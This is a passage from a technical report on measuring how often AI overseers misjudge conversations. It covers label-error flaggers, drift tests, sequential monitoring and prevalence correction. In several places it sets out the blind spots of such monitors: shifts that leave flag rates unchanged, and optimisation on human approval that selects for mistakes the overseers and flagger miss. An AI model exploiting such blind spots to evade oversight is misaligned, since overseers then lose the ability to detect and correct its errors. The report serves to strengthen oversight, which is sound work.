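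Residuals are good for finding isolated rating errors, but they can flag the correct labels when most raters make the same mistake. If raters prefer the worse answer 70% of the time on some kind of question, the reward model learns to prefer it too, and the labels that contradict the model are the 30% that are correct. Removing or reversing those labels would leave only wrong ones. A reward model that generalises well from other kinds of question might avoid this, but a developer couldn't tell from the residuals whether it had.

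Disagreement between models trained on different data is less affected by the problem. Yeh and Li marked a label as wrong when more than half of six public reward models preferred the rejected answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the cleaned data and had a separate reward model score its responses. Removing the marked comparisons raised the average score on all four datasets they tried, for instance from 6.00 to 7.29 on HH-RLHF and from 6.32 to 8.48 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

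Reversing the same labels instead of removing them lowered the score on three of the four datasets, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it fell to 3.18. Reversing them should have helped if the committee had been right about nearly all of them, so many of the marked labels were probably correct or belonged to pairs with no clear winner. Yeh and Li did not measure how many of the marked labels were actually wrong, because the datasets have no reference judgements, so their benchmark provides neither a hit rate nor a false-flag rate. The scoring has a related weakness, because if the committee and the scoring model both overrate some kind of bad answer, cleaning the data to favour that kind of answer counts as an improvement.

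### Influence functions and a small trusted set

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, anchored their flagger to a set of comparisons that they had chosen to be free of the bias in question. An influence function estimates how a model's error on this trusted set would change if one training example counted slightly more. For training example i, it is

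influence(i) = −g(trusted)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(i).

Here g(i) is the gradient of the model's loss on the example, which is the direction of parameter change that increases the loss fastest, and g(trusted) is the same gradient for the trusted set. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The product −H⁻¹g(i) approximates how the parameters would move if the example had more weight in training, and multiplying it by g(trusted) gives the resulting change in loss on the trusted set. A large positive value means that the example's label makes the model worse at predicting the trusted labels, so the flagger marks it.

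Calculating H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a large model. Min and colleagues used an existing approximation and compressed each example's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 examples took about 11 hours, compared with 29 hours using the approximation without compression.

They tested the method by planting errors in a set of 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. For length bias, they simulated raters who always chose the longer answer on 20% of the data, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. For sycophancy bias, they reversed 4.17% of labels to favour the more flattering or agreeable answer, as scored by two language models. The trusted set for length bias had 2,629 comparisons in which raters had chosen the shorter answer, and the one for sycophancy bias had 171 in which they had chosen the less sycophantic answer.

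The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen planted error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered label. Guessing gives 0.5. The last row follows from the rows above it.

| | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Labels reversed | 6.56% | 4.17% |
| AUC, influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| AUC, best other scoring method | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| False-flag rate at a hit rate of 0.80 | 0.336 | 0.511 |
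| Share of flags that are planted errors | 14% | 6% |

Influence functions clearly beat the alternatives, including the reward model's confidence and measures of distance from the trusted set. They also found more planted errors than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same false-flag rates, although both models date from 2024 and current ones may do better.

But they are weak flaggers. If overseers misjudged 2% of cases, a flagger with the length detector's rates would flag about 35% of all cases. An expert reviewing the flagged cases would find one misjudged case in every 22, compared with one in three for the hypothetical flagger. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false flags but also catch fewer misjudged cases.

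The results depended heavily on the choice of trusted set. When Min and colleagues replaced the trusted comparisons in which raters had chosen the shorter answer with ones in which they had chosen the longer, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202, even though the training labels were the same. Reversing the second detector's rankings would give an AUC of 0.798, almost identical to the first. This is the problem of the two worlds in a real dataset, because choosing a trusted set amounts to assuming one of the worlds.

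The trusted set can be small, since performance levelled off at about 50 comparisons for length bias and 100 for sycophancy. But it has to resemble the data, because a set of 145 comparisons from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, gave an AUC of only 0.620. The researchers also had to know which bias they were looking for. They built the trusted set for length bias by keeping only existing labels where the shorter answer had won, which they would have had no reason to do unless they already suspected that bias.

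Changing labels to match a trusted set can also overcorrect. Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the highest influence scores, retrained the reward model, and tested it on comparisons that favoured short answers. When they reversed one and a half times as many labels as they had corrupted, accuracy on these comparisons rose from 50% to 64%, compared with 59% for a model trained on the original, uncorrupted data. They suggest that the extra reversals repaired biased labels already in the dataset. However, accuracy on comparisons that favoured long answers fell to 38%, compared with 42% for the model trained on the original data, so the reward model may just have learned to prefer short answers.

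The paper's survey of unaltered data is better evidence that the method finds real mistakes. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the 100 comparisons with the highest influence scores and 100 chosen at random, without seeing the original labels. When the scores came from the trusted set for length, the annotators disagreed with the original label on 47 of the high-scoring comparisons and 13 of the random ones. With the trusted set for sycophancy, they disagreed on 55 and 33. Some of these disagreements are presumably differences of taste, since the annotators disagreed with a third of the random labels in the sycophancy data.

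The survey also suggests that such a short list misses most of the wrong labels. If 13% of the 15,000 labels in the length experiment were wrong, there were about 1,950 wrong labels, and the top 100 contained 47 of them, or about 2%. The estimate is rough because it rests on 13 cases, but finding most of the mistakes is clearly much harder than finding some.

In a separate simulation, Min and colleagues tested whether expert labels could correct a rater's systematic mistakes. The simulated non-expert labelled 8,218 pairs of answers and gave too much weight to qualities such as verbosity. The researchers used 432 pairs labelled by a simulated expert to calculate influence scores and find the most harmful labels, then fitted a classifier to those labels to produce new weights. Agreement with the expert rose from 73% to about 89%. Two methods based on distance from the expert's examples made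 agreement worse. The task was easier than a real one because both raters saw identical scores for each quality and differed only in how they weighted them.

Residuals, committee votes and influence functions all score a label, so they can't be used directly on most live conversations, which have neither a label nor a second answer to compare with. A developer could train a classifier to recognise cases that resemble the ones these methods flag, but would then have to measure its hit rate and false-flag rate on audited cases, since the figures for finding bad labels wouldn't carry over to live traffic.

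The trusted set would also need to change, because one built around length will mostly reveal mistakes about length. A random sample of conversations with reference judgements avoids having to guess the kind of mistake in advance, but if 2% of conversations are misjudged, a sample of 50 will contain only one misjudged case on average.

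## What does an alarm that traffic has changed tell us?

A developer who can't get reference judgements for live conversations can still test whether the conversations have changed. The usual tests compare deployment data with source data and raise an alarm when the two differ more than chance would explain. These tests need no judgements, so they can run on all traffic. But an alarm is only loosely related to the misjudged share α, because traffic often changes in ways that don't affect α, and α can rise without triggering an alarm.

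### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that source and deployment cases come from the same distribution. Conversations are too complicated to compare directly, so the developer first reduces each one to a few features, such as its length, its topic and the flagger's score, then compares the distribution of each feature in the two samples. For a score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the samples in the fraction of cases below any given value. For categories such as topics, a chi-squared test compares the counts in each sample with those expected if the mix were the same in both.

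Each comparison produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. A developer who raises the alarm whenever p is below 0.05 will get a false alarm in 5% of tests on unchanged traffic. With 20 independent summaries, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, so the developer would raise the alarm only if at least one of the 20 p-values was below 0.0025. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate within 5% but makes real changes harder to detect.

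The chance of detecting a real change of a given size is the test's *power*. In the running example, the simplest summary is whether the flagger marks a conversation, which happens in 4.34% of source cases and 5.0% of deployment cases. The number of cases needed from each period for 80% power, with a 5% false-alarm rate, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Putting in 0.0434 and 0.050 gives about 16,000 cases from each period. The hypothetical assistant has that many conversations in half a day.

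If the developer instead tests all of its traffic, and each period contains a million conversations, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise as small as 0.08 percentage points. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes how user prompts drift after deployment, so changes that small probably happen every month. The alarm would then go off almost every month, mostly because the developer has so much data.

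The formula also assumes that conversations are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed traffic is not independent, because users adapt to earlier responses and tools feed their outputs into later prompts. Suppose conversations come in groups of ten from the same user, and the flagger marks either all ten or none. The 16,000 conversations would then carry as much information as 1,600 independent ones, and the developer would need 160,000.

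### Comparing a classifier's outputs

Lipton and colleagues proposed using the outputs of an existing classifier as the summary, a method known as black-box shift detection. They showed that under label shift, the data have changed exactly when the distribution of the classifier's outputs has changed, provided its confusion matrix is invertible. For a flagger with two outputs, this condition means that the hit rate differs from the false-flag rate. The same mathematics can be used to estimate the new share, which the next section covers.

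In practice, the classifier also has to be fairly accurate. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, prove that for some label shifts the test becomes less sensitive as the classifier's accuracy falls, and they found the same pattern for other kinds of shift in experiments on 21 tabular datasets. If α rose from 2% to 3% and the hypothetical flagger's hit rate and false-flag rate stayed the same, the share of cases it flags would rise from 4.3% to 5.0%. For a flagger as weak as Min and colleagues' length-bias detector, with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-flag rate of 0.336, the share would rise only from 34.5% to 35.0%. Detecting that smaller change would take about 165,000 cases from each period, ten times as many as the hypothetical flagger would need.

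### How many samples detection took in experiments

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of carrying out these steps on two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. They simulated ten kinds of shift, including added noise, rotated or shifted images, and the removal of some or all examples of one class. They applied most shifts to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, then ran each test on 10 to 10,000 images from the altered data.

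Black-box shift detection worked best overall. It ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the probabilities that an image classifier assigned to each class, with a Bonferroni correction. The table gives the percentage of tests in which it detected a shift.

| | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All simulated shifts | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Large shifts | 82% | 96% | 100% |
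| Small shifts | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Shifts affecting 10% of images | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| Examples of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |

The shifts in the last row are the closest to a change in α, because removing examples of a class changes each class's share of the data but not what its examples look like. Even with 10,000 images, the test missed 30% of these shifts. The affected class made up about a tenth of the data, whereas misjudged cases make up a fiftieth of the hypothetical assistant's traffic.

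Rabanser and colleagues also tried to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They trained a second classifier to distinguish source images from altered ones, picked the images it most confidently assigned to the altered data, and checked the original classifier's accuracy on those images against their true labels. They report that this worked with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. But they don't give an error rate for the check, and they acknowledge that access to true labels is a strong assumption.

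For the developer, a true label is a reference judgement, so this check amounts to auditing the most unfamiliar conversations. It could find a new topic that overseers judge badly. It would not estimate α, because the most unfamiliar conversations aren't a random sample of traffic. It could also miss misjudged cases that look ordinary.

Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one experiment, the source data showed objects from one side and the deployment data showed them from the other. The test detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The test also raised an alarm on the original MNIST data. The researchers traced this alarm to the sixes, which leaned slightly further to the right in the training set than in the test set. The difference was real (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) but had no practical effect on the classifier.

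### Two cases in which the alarm misleads

Suppose that half of an assistant's conversations are about recipes and half are about homework, and that 2% of each are misjudged. The flagger marks 70% of the misjudged conversations in both groups, but it also wrongly marks 1% of the well-judged recipe conversations and 5% of the well-judged homework ones. When the school term starts, homework rises to 80% of traffic. A test on topics would need only about 36 conversations from each period to detect this change with 80% power. A test on flags would also raise an alarm, because the share of conversations marked rises from 4.34% to 5.5%. But α stays at 2%, because recipe and homework conversations are misjudged at the same rate.

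In the second case, α doubles from 2% to 4%. The extra misjudged cases are of a new kind, such as tax answers that cite a real rule but apply it to the wrong year, and the flagger marks only 3% of them, the same rate as for well-judged cases. The fraction of conversations that it marks is then

0.02 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 0.0434,

which is the same as before. More data wouldn't help, since there is no difference in flags to detect. A different summary might reveal the change, but only if the new cases differ from the old traffic in length, topic or something else that the developer measures.

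Rabanser and colleagues note that shifts that leave a given summary unchanged are easy to construct, but they guess that such shifts are very unlikely unless someone is trying to evade the test. This may be too optimistic here, because a developer who trains a model on human approval, or filters its answers with the flagger, unintentionally selects for mistakes that overseers and the flagger miss.

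### Checking the data continuously

A developer will usually run a test repeatedly. If they run twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 46%. Testing after every conversation raises that chance further. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a fixed-sample test run indefinitely will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing has changed.

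Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured false alarms while monitoring a language model that scores other models' answers. When Li reran a standard test after every observation, it raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another. An anytime-valid test, whose false-alarm limit holds however often the developer checks, raised false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams on each dataset.

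An anytime-valid test can be thought of as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether the flagger will mark each conversation. The odds are fair if the flagged share is still 4.34%, so in that case the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. With a suitable stake, each flagged conversation multiplies the gambler's money by 1.152 and each unflagged one by 0.993. If the share hasn't changed, a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars to 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every conversation, raise the alarm at 20 dollars, and have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

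If the flagged share is really 5.0%, the gambler reaches 20 dollars after about 6,000 conversations on average. This assumes the developer knows the 4.34% exactly and chose the best stake for a rise to 5.0%. A real test would usually take longer, because the developer has to allow for error in the source figure and work out the stake along the way. The bets also have to be fair given everything that has happened so far. If one user starts a run of conversations on a topic that the flagger often marks, the gambler can make money from that run even though the overall share hasn't changed.

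### Testing for harm, with labels

The bets above are about flags, so they can only detect changes in flags. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, apply the same idea to a model's errors. They choose a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and use labelled source data to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average loss before deployment. As labels arrive for deployment cases, they update a lower confidence bound on the average loss since deployment began. The alarm goes off when

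lower bound for deployment > upper bound for source + tolerance.

The tolerance is the increase the developer is willing to ignore. If the loss is 1 for a misjudged case and 0 for any other, the average loss is α.

Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that if the average loss never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance that their test ever raises an alarm is at most a chosen limit, such as 5%. The proof assumes a bounded loss and independent cases, but not covariate shift or label shift, and the distribution can keep changing. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a harmful change, or that it will do so quickly.

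In one experiment, a network trained on MNIST classified digits with various distortions. Moving the digits within the frame looks like the mildest distortion to a person, but it was the only one that consistently raised the alarm for a ten-point increase in errors. On photographs with different levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently caused a significant drop in performance. A test for any change in the images could have raised alarms for distortions that had little effect on performance.

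The tolerances in these experiments would be too large for the misjudged share. In their main simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas treated a five-point drop in accuracy as significant. With a five-point tolerance, a rise in α from 2% to 6% would count as harmless. To detect a rise of one point, a developer would need a much smaller tolerance and many more labels.

Averaging over the whole deployment also makes late changes hard to see. If α is 2% for ten months and 4% in the eleventh, the average is only 2.2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas address this by starting a new test at every time point and raising the alarm when any test does. However, this weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ observations before a false alarm, where δ is the limit on each test's probability of a false alarm. At δ = 0.05, that is only 20 observations. A developer who wanted to guarantee an average of at least a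 million would have to set δ to one in a million, which would make real changes slower to detect.

With labels, the test gives some information about the size of α, because it puts a lower bound on the average share of misjudged cases. But the labels have to be reference judgements on a representative sample of deployment cases, and the developer was trying to avoid paying for those. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) belongs to the same line of work, and a later section covers how many audits such monitors need.

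### Testing for harm, without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the deployment labels with a second model that estimates the first model's errors. The method uses labelled source data to choose two thresholds, one for what counts as a large error and one for the estimate above which a case is flagged. It picks the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. The second model can be fairly inaccurate, as long as it mostly ranks large errors above small ones.

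In this report's terms, the second model is a flagger. The method's one assumption about it is that false flags make up no larger a share of all traffic in deployment than in the source data. In the running example, false flags are 2.94% of source traffic. If their share is no higher in deployment, then at least 5.0% − 2.94% = 2.06% of deployment cases are both flagged and misjudged, so α must be at least 2.06%.

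Amoukou and colleagues propose two tests. The first compares this minimum with the misjudged share in the source data. In the example, 2.06% exceeds 2% by much less than the margin of error, which is nearly a percentage point in either direction for a calibration set of 1,000 audited cases. If the assumption holds, the theorem for this test limits the chance of ever raising an alarm when the share of large errors has not risen by more than the tolerance.

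The second test has more power and produced the paper's main results. It compares the 2.06% with the share of source cases that were both flagged and misjudged, which is 1.4%. The difference is 0.66 points, exactly the rise in the flagged share from 4.34% to 5.0%, because the test subtracts both the false flags and the true flags in the source data, which together are all of the source flags. Apart from the margins of error, the test therefore checks whether the flagger marks a larger share of cases than it did in the source data. The source labels help to choose the thresholds, but whether an alarm indicates harm depends on the assumption about false flags.

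Even with that assumption, the second test's guarantee covers only misjudged cases that the flagger catches. If the hit rate rose from 0.70 to 0.90 while α stayed at 2%, the share of cases that were both flagged and misjudged would rise from 1.4% to 1.8%. The test could then correctly detect a rise in that share even though misjudged cases were no more common than before.

The assumption about false flags held only about half of the time when Amoukou and colleagues checked it across their experiments. They consider the violations small because false flags usually rose by less than one percentage point of all cases. That may be small when large errors are common, as in their experiments, where the definition of a large error could cover up to half of the source cases. But for the hypothetical assistant, one point is half of α and more than the entire rise in flags. The school term in the earlier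 example raises false flags from 2.9% to 4.1% of traffic, so the test would eventually raise an alarm even though α hadn't changed.

The results are good in the settings tested. On four tabular datasets with simulated shifts, the second test detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. For models trained on 2014 census data from single US states and applied to other states and years, it detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. In this second setting, averaging the second model's error estimates detected only 1% of harmful shifts.

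A comparison with another method, Detectron, shows that keeping false alarms rare can mean missing more harmful shifts. Detectron trains new classifiers to disagree with the original one on deployment data. In 1,700 batches of 1,000 cases in which nothing had yet changed, it raised 1,493 alarms, while Amoukou and colleagues' test raised none. With 3,000 cases, after the shifts had begun, Detectron detected 98% of the harmful ones and their test detected 63%.

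Later methods also depend on assumptions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) goes further than a false-alarm limit by proving that its method detects harmful changes with high probability, but the proof holds only under conditions on the shift and on how the true labels arise. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns foundation models for tabular data, states that no absolute limit on false alarms is possible once the data have shifted, even harmlessly. Its method raises an alarm only if a test for change and a test for harm both do. This can remove false alarms but can't catch harm that the test for change misses, which the paper calls "silent harm" and considers rare in practice. In the example where α doubles and the flags stay the same, a monitor that required a change in flags would miss the doubling.

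### Tests on reward models and language models

Researchers have tried some of these ideas on reward models, which developers use to judge answers. In an early example, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model that compared English summaries and translated its inputs into French, Spanish and German. Its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% when only the prompts were translated, and to 65.7% when only the responses were. When they tried to detect the translated text from the reward model's scores alone, the AUC was 0.63 for prompts and 0.73 for responses. Simple software can tell French from English almost perfectly, so the scores contained little of the available information about the shift.

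More elaborate statistics don't necessarily explain why a reward model gets worse. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares preference datasets that differ in prompt length, response length and annotation standards. These features change together, so the paper concludes that its measurements can't single out any of them as the cause of the lost accuracy. For α, it matters a great deal whether the cause is longer responses or different annotation standards, because different standards change what counts as a correct judgement.

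The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking reward scores, rejection rates and disagreement between verifiers after deployment. This is sensible, but what a developer tracks largely determines which changes they can find. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with language models that choose from a list of options, for instance to sort news stories by subject. Each simulated stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 items of which 25%, 50% or 100% came from a shifted source. The study compared detectors that tracked the model's confidence, its internal representation of the input, an estimated risk of error, and the labels it predicted in a moving window of 50 items.

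Nearly all the detectors easily detected a switch to new subject matter. But when the only change was how often each answer was the correct one, the detectors based on confidence, representations and estimated risk detected at most 1% of the shifts. Each item still looked normal, and the model was as confident as before. When all later items came from the shifted source, the test on predicted labels detected 95% of these shifts with a small model and 99% with a larger one, after about 36 items.

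A rise in α under label shift is this kind of change, so the result favours comparing flags over tracking a model's confidence. Detection would be slower in the running example, though. Saeed and colleagues made some answers 10 or 100 times as common as others, whereas a window of 50 conversations in the example would contain 2.2 flags on average before the change and 2.5 afterwards. The test on predicted labels also had false-alarm rates of 6% and 10%, although the researchers had used simulated streams to set its threshold for 5%. The changes it caught did not reduce the models' accuracy, so a developer who treated its alarms as signs of harm would have been wrong.

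### When the overseers change

None of the label-free tests can detect a change in the overseers if the cases stay the same. Li has a partial solution for automated overseers. The language model that acts as judge regularly rescores a fixed set of answers with human labels. Since the answers and labels stay the same, any shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. A separate test monitors the product itself. When both tests raise an alarm at around the same time, the method attributes both alarms to the judge, since a changed judge can make the product appear worse.

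Li tested this by replacing one version of Google's Gemini with another that gave slightly higher scores. With 200 anchor answers and one new scoring for every five items in the stream, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one scoring for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

A developer could do something similar with human raters by mixing audited cases into their work. Raters might recognise repeated cases, so the developer would need enough cases that no one sees the same one twice. Raters would also have to see the cases in normal working conditions, since a test at the start of a shift wouldn't show how they judge when tired. An alarm would then be evidence that the raters' judgements had changed on the kinds of case in the set. To work out the effect on α, the developer would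 still need to know how common those kinds of case are in live traffic.

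## Can label-shift estimation turn flagged traffic into a share?

If the rise in flags from 4.3% to 5.0% of conversations comes from a label shift, a formula can turn the 5.0% into an estimate of the misjudged share. Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to estimate how many people have a disease from how many test positive. When misjudged cases are rare, a small error in the false-flag rate can double or halve the estimate.

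### From flags to a share

The hit rate τ applies to the fraction α of conversations that are misjudged, and the false-flag rate φ to the remaining 1 − α. By the law of total probability, the fraction of all conversations that the flagger marks is

q = ατ + (1 − α)φ.

Solving for α gives

α = (q − φ) / (τ − φ).

The numerator is the flagged fraction minus the fraction that would be flagged even if no conversation were misjudged. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the amount by which the flagged fraction would rise if α went from 0 to 1. In the running example, q is 0.050, τ is 0.70 and φ is 0.03, so α = 0.020/0.67, or 3.0%. If label shift holds, the misjudged share has risen by half from its source value of 2%.

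The estimate depends heavily on the false-flag rate, φ. If φ is really 0.04, the formula gives 0.010/0.66, or 1.5%, and the share has fallen. The hit rate, τ, matters much less, and values from 0.60 to 0.80 give an α between 3.5% and 2.6%. An error in φ matters more because it applies to the 97% of conversations that are well-judged, while an error in τ applies only to the other 3%.

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave this correction. Lipton and colleagues derived it again in 2018 for classifiers with any number of categories, calling it black-box shift estimation (BBSE). After submitting their paper, they learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner in 1966. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), for example,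 applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers.

### How precise the estimate is

A medical example shows how much the estimate can depend on a few audited cases. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses the correction to estimate how many pregnant participants in an East African survey had HIV. Of 225 who took a rapid test, 12 tested positive (5.3%). An earlier validation study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. With no false positives among the 32, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been below zero.

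The standard error comes from a formula with three terms. Let N be the number of deployment conversations, n₀ the number of audited well-judged cases and n₁ the number of audited misjudged cases. Then

(standard error)² = [q(1 − q)/N + (1 − α)²φ(1 − φ)/n₀ + α²τ(1 − τ)/n₁] / (τ − φ)².

With a million conversations, the first term alone would give a 95% margin of less than 0.1 points. With 1,000 audited well-judged cases, uncertainty in φ alone would give a margin of about 1.5 points. A random source sample containing that many well-judged cases would include only about 20 misjudged ones, so uncertainty in τ alone would give a margin of 0.9 points. With all three combined, the estimate is 3.0% ± 1.8 points. This interval includes 2%, so on this evidence the share may not have risen.

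This calculation assumes that the errors are normally distributed, which is a poor assumption for small counts. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's own confidence interval performs poorly for this reason. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) improves the interval by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count and slightly moving the interval's centre. In the example, the improved interval runs from 1.3% to 5.0%.

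Under label shift, the developer can measure the change in α more precisely than its level. Subtracting the equation for source data from the one for deployment data gives

change in α = (change in q) / (τ − φ).

Here φ appears only in the denominator, where an error of one percentage point has little effect. The flagged fraction rose by 0.66 points, so α rose by about 1.0 point. Even with the hit rate estimated from only 20 misjudged cases, the rise is between about 0.8 and 1.5 points. The developer can be fairly sure that the share rose, provided that label shift holds and that they have also run the flagger on plenty of source traffic.

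Rarer cases make the level harder to estimate. If α were 0.1%, the hypothetical flagger would mark 30 well-judged conversations for every 0.7 misjudged ones, and a tiny error in φ would make the estimate badly wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports the same difficulty with rare violations on a content platform. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so the platform uses most of its validation budget on confirmed negatives. Where the false-positive rate is far below the measured prevalence, the paper recommends monitoring the error rates instead of always applying the correction. The developer in the running example can't skip the correction, because false flags make up more than half of all flags.

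Narrowing the population can help. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) counts mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes, where the prevalence was near one in a thousand. It applied the correction only to a subset of reports in which the apparent prevalence was about a thousand times higher. A developer could apply the formula to one kind of conversation in which overseers often err. This would give the misjudged share for that kind of conversation but no information about the rest of the traffic.

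A low hit rate can also leave a checker with no flags at all, and the correction then can't recover the true rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checked conversations with customer-service agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the problems. The paper concludes that when such a checker flags nothing, only independent human data can put a limit on the true rate. Even when the checker did flag something, the paper treats its correction, a three- to sixfold increase, as only a rough guide, partly because it measured the hit rate per type of problem, whereas the formula needs it per conversational turn. Likewise, a developer who counts flags per conversation needs a hit rate per conversation.

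### What the BBSE theorem requires

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true share under three assumptions:

1. The data change by label shift.
2. Every category that occurs in deployment also occurs in the source data.
3. The classifier's confusion matrix is invertible (here, τ ≠ φ), as black-box shift detection also requires.

The proof uses the first assumption only to show that the hit rate and false-flag rate stay the same, so conversations can change in other ways as long as these two rates don't. With only two categories, the second assumption requires only that the source data contain some misjudged cases. It still allows new kinds of misjudged case, which would break the first assumption if their hit rate were different.

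The confusion matrix holds the joint frequencies of flags and true categories. In the source data it is

| | Misjudged | Well-judged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.0140 | 0.0294 |
| Not flagged | 0.0060 | 0.9506 |

BBSE solves for a ratio for each category that shows how much more or less common the category has become. Multiplying each column by its ratio and adding across each row must give the flagged and unflagged fractions in deployment. Here the ratios are 1.49 for misjudged cases and 0.99 for well-judged ones. Multiplying the earlier 2% share of misjudged cases by 1.49 gives 3.0%, as before.

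The theorem limits the error in these ratios. Write w for the list of true ratios, ŵ for the estimate, n for the number of audited source cases, k for the number of categories and c for a constant. If n is greater than 80 log n/σ², then with high probability

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n/n + k log N/N).

Here σ (σ_min in the paper) is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. When σ is near zero, small errors in the flagged fraction can produce large errors in the ratios. The condition on n ensures that sampling error can't make the estimated matrix non-invertible.

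For a perfect flagger, σ equals the share of the rarest category, which is 0.02 in the source data. The condition becomes n > 200,000 log n, so the guarantee holds only above about three million audited cases. For the hypothetical flagger, σ is 0.014 and the threshold is 6.6 million. If misjudged cases made up half of the calibration set, σ would be 0.5 for the perfect flagger and 0.32 for the hypothetical one, and the thresholds would fall to about 2,500 and 7,100 audited cases.

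These numbers are enough for the proof, but a developer doesn't need that many audits. A perfect flagger needs no calibration, since the fraction it marks is α, and a million conversations would give α to within 0.03 percentage points. Yet even with three million audits, the theorem's bound for this flagger would allow an error of about 3 in a ratio whose true value is about 1.5. The theorem shows that the method converges and that rare categories weaken the guarantee, but the standard-error formula is a better guide to how many audits to run.

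### Choosing which cases to audit

Misjudged cases can make up a far larger share of the calibration set than of live traffic. The hit rate is measured only on misjudged cases and the false-flag rate only on well-judged ones, so the mix of the two doesn't affect either rate. When nothing is known about the future mix and the developer can choose which categories to label, Lipton and colleagues recommend equal numbers from each.

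Equal numbers are a poor choice when the developer already knows that misjudged cases are rare. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, for example of ten cases of each kind, followed by a split of roughly

n₀/n₁ = (1/q − 1) × √(φ/(1 − τ)),

which in the running example is six well-judged cases for every misjudged one. The standard-error formula gives these margins for 1,000 audited cases:

| Calibration set | Well-judged | Misjudged | Margin on α |
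|---|---|---|---|
| Random source sample | 980 | 20 | ±1.8 points |
| Equal numbers | 500 | 500 | ±2.2 points |
| Lee and colleagues' rule | 857 | 143 | ±1.7 points |
| Exact optimum | 924 | 76 | ±1.7 points |

The rule assumes that the flagger makes few errors of either kind. It differs from the exact optimum mainly because it uses the flagged fraction, 5%, in place of the misjudged share, 3%, but this has almost no effect. The gain over a random sample is also small, and the table leaves out the audits needed to find the misjudged cases. At 2% prevalence, finding 143 of them takes about 7,150 random audits. Using all of those audits for the estimate would reduce the margin to about 0.7 points.

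If a developer collects misjudged cases from the flagged pile, where they are much more common, the estimated hit rate will be 100%, because the flagger has marked every case there. The formula would then give α = 0.020/0.97, or 2.1%, and most of the rise would disappear. Oversampling misjudged cases is safe only if those the flagger catches are as likely to enter the set as those it misses.

Weighting can correct for sampling by flag. Suppose the developer audits 500 flagged and 500 unflagged source cases. About 161 of the flagged cases and three of the unflagged ones will be misjudged, so the unweighted hit rate is 98% and the unweighted false-flag rate is 41%. Weighting each audited case by the number of source conversations it represents returns the rates to about 70% and 3%. *Counting the Uncounted* uses weights of this kind. However, the corrected hit rate depends on the three misjudged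 unflagged cases, each of which stands for about 1,900 conversations.

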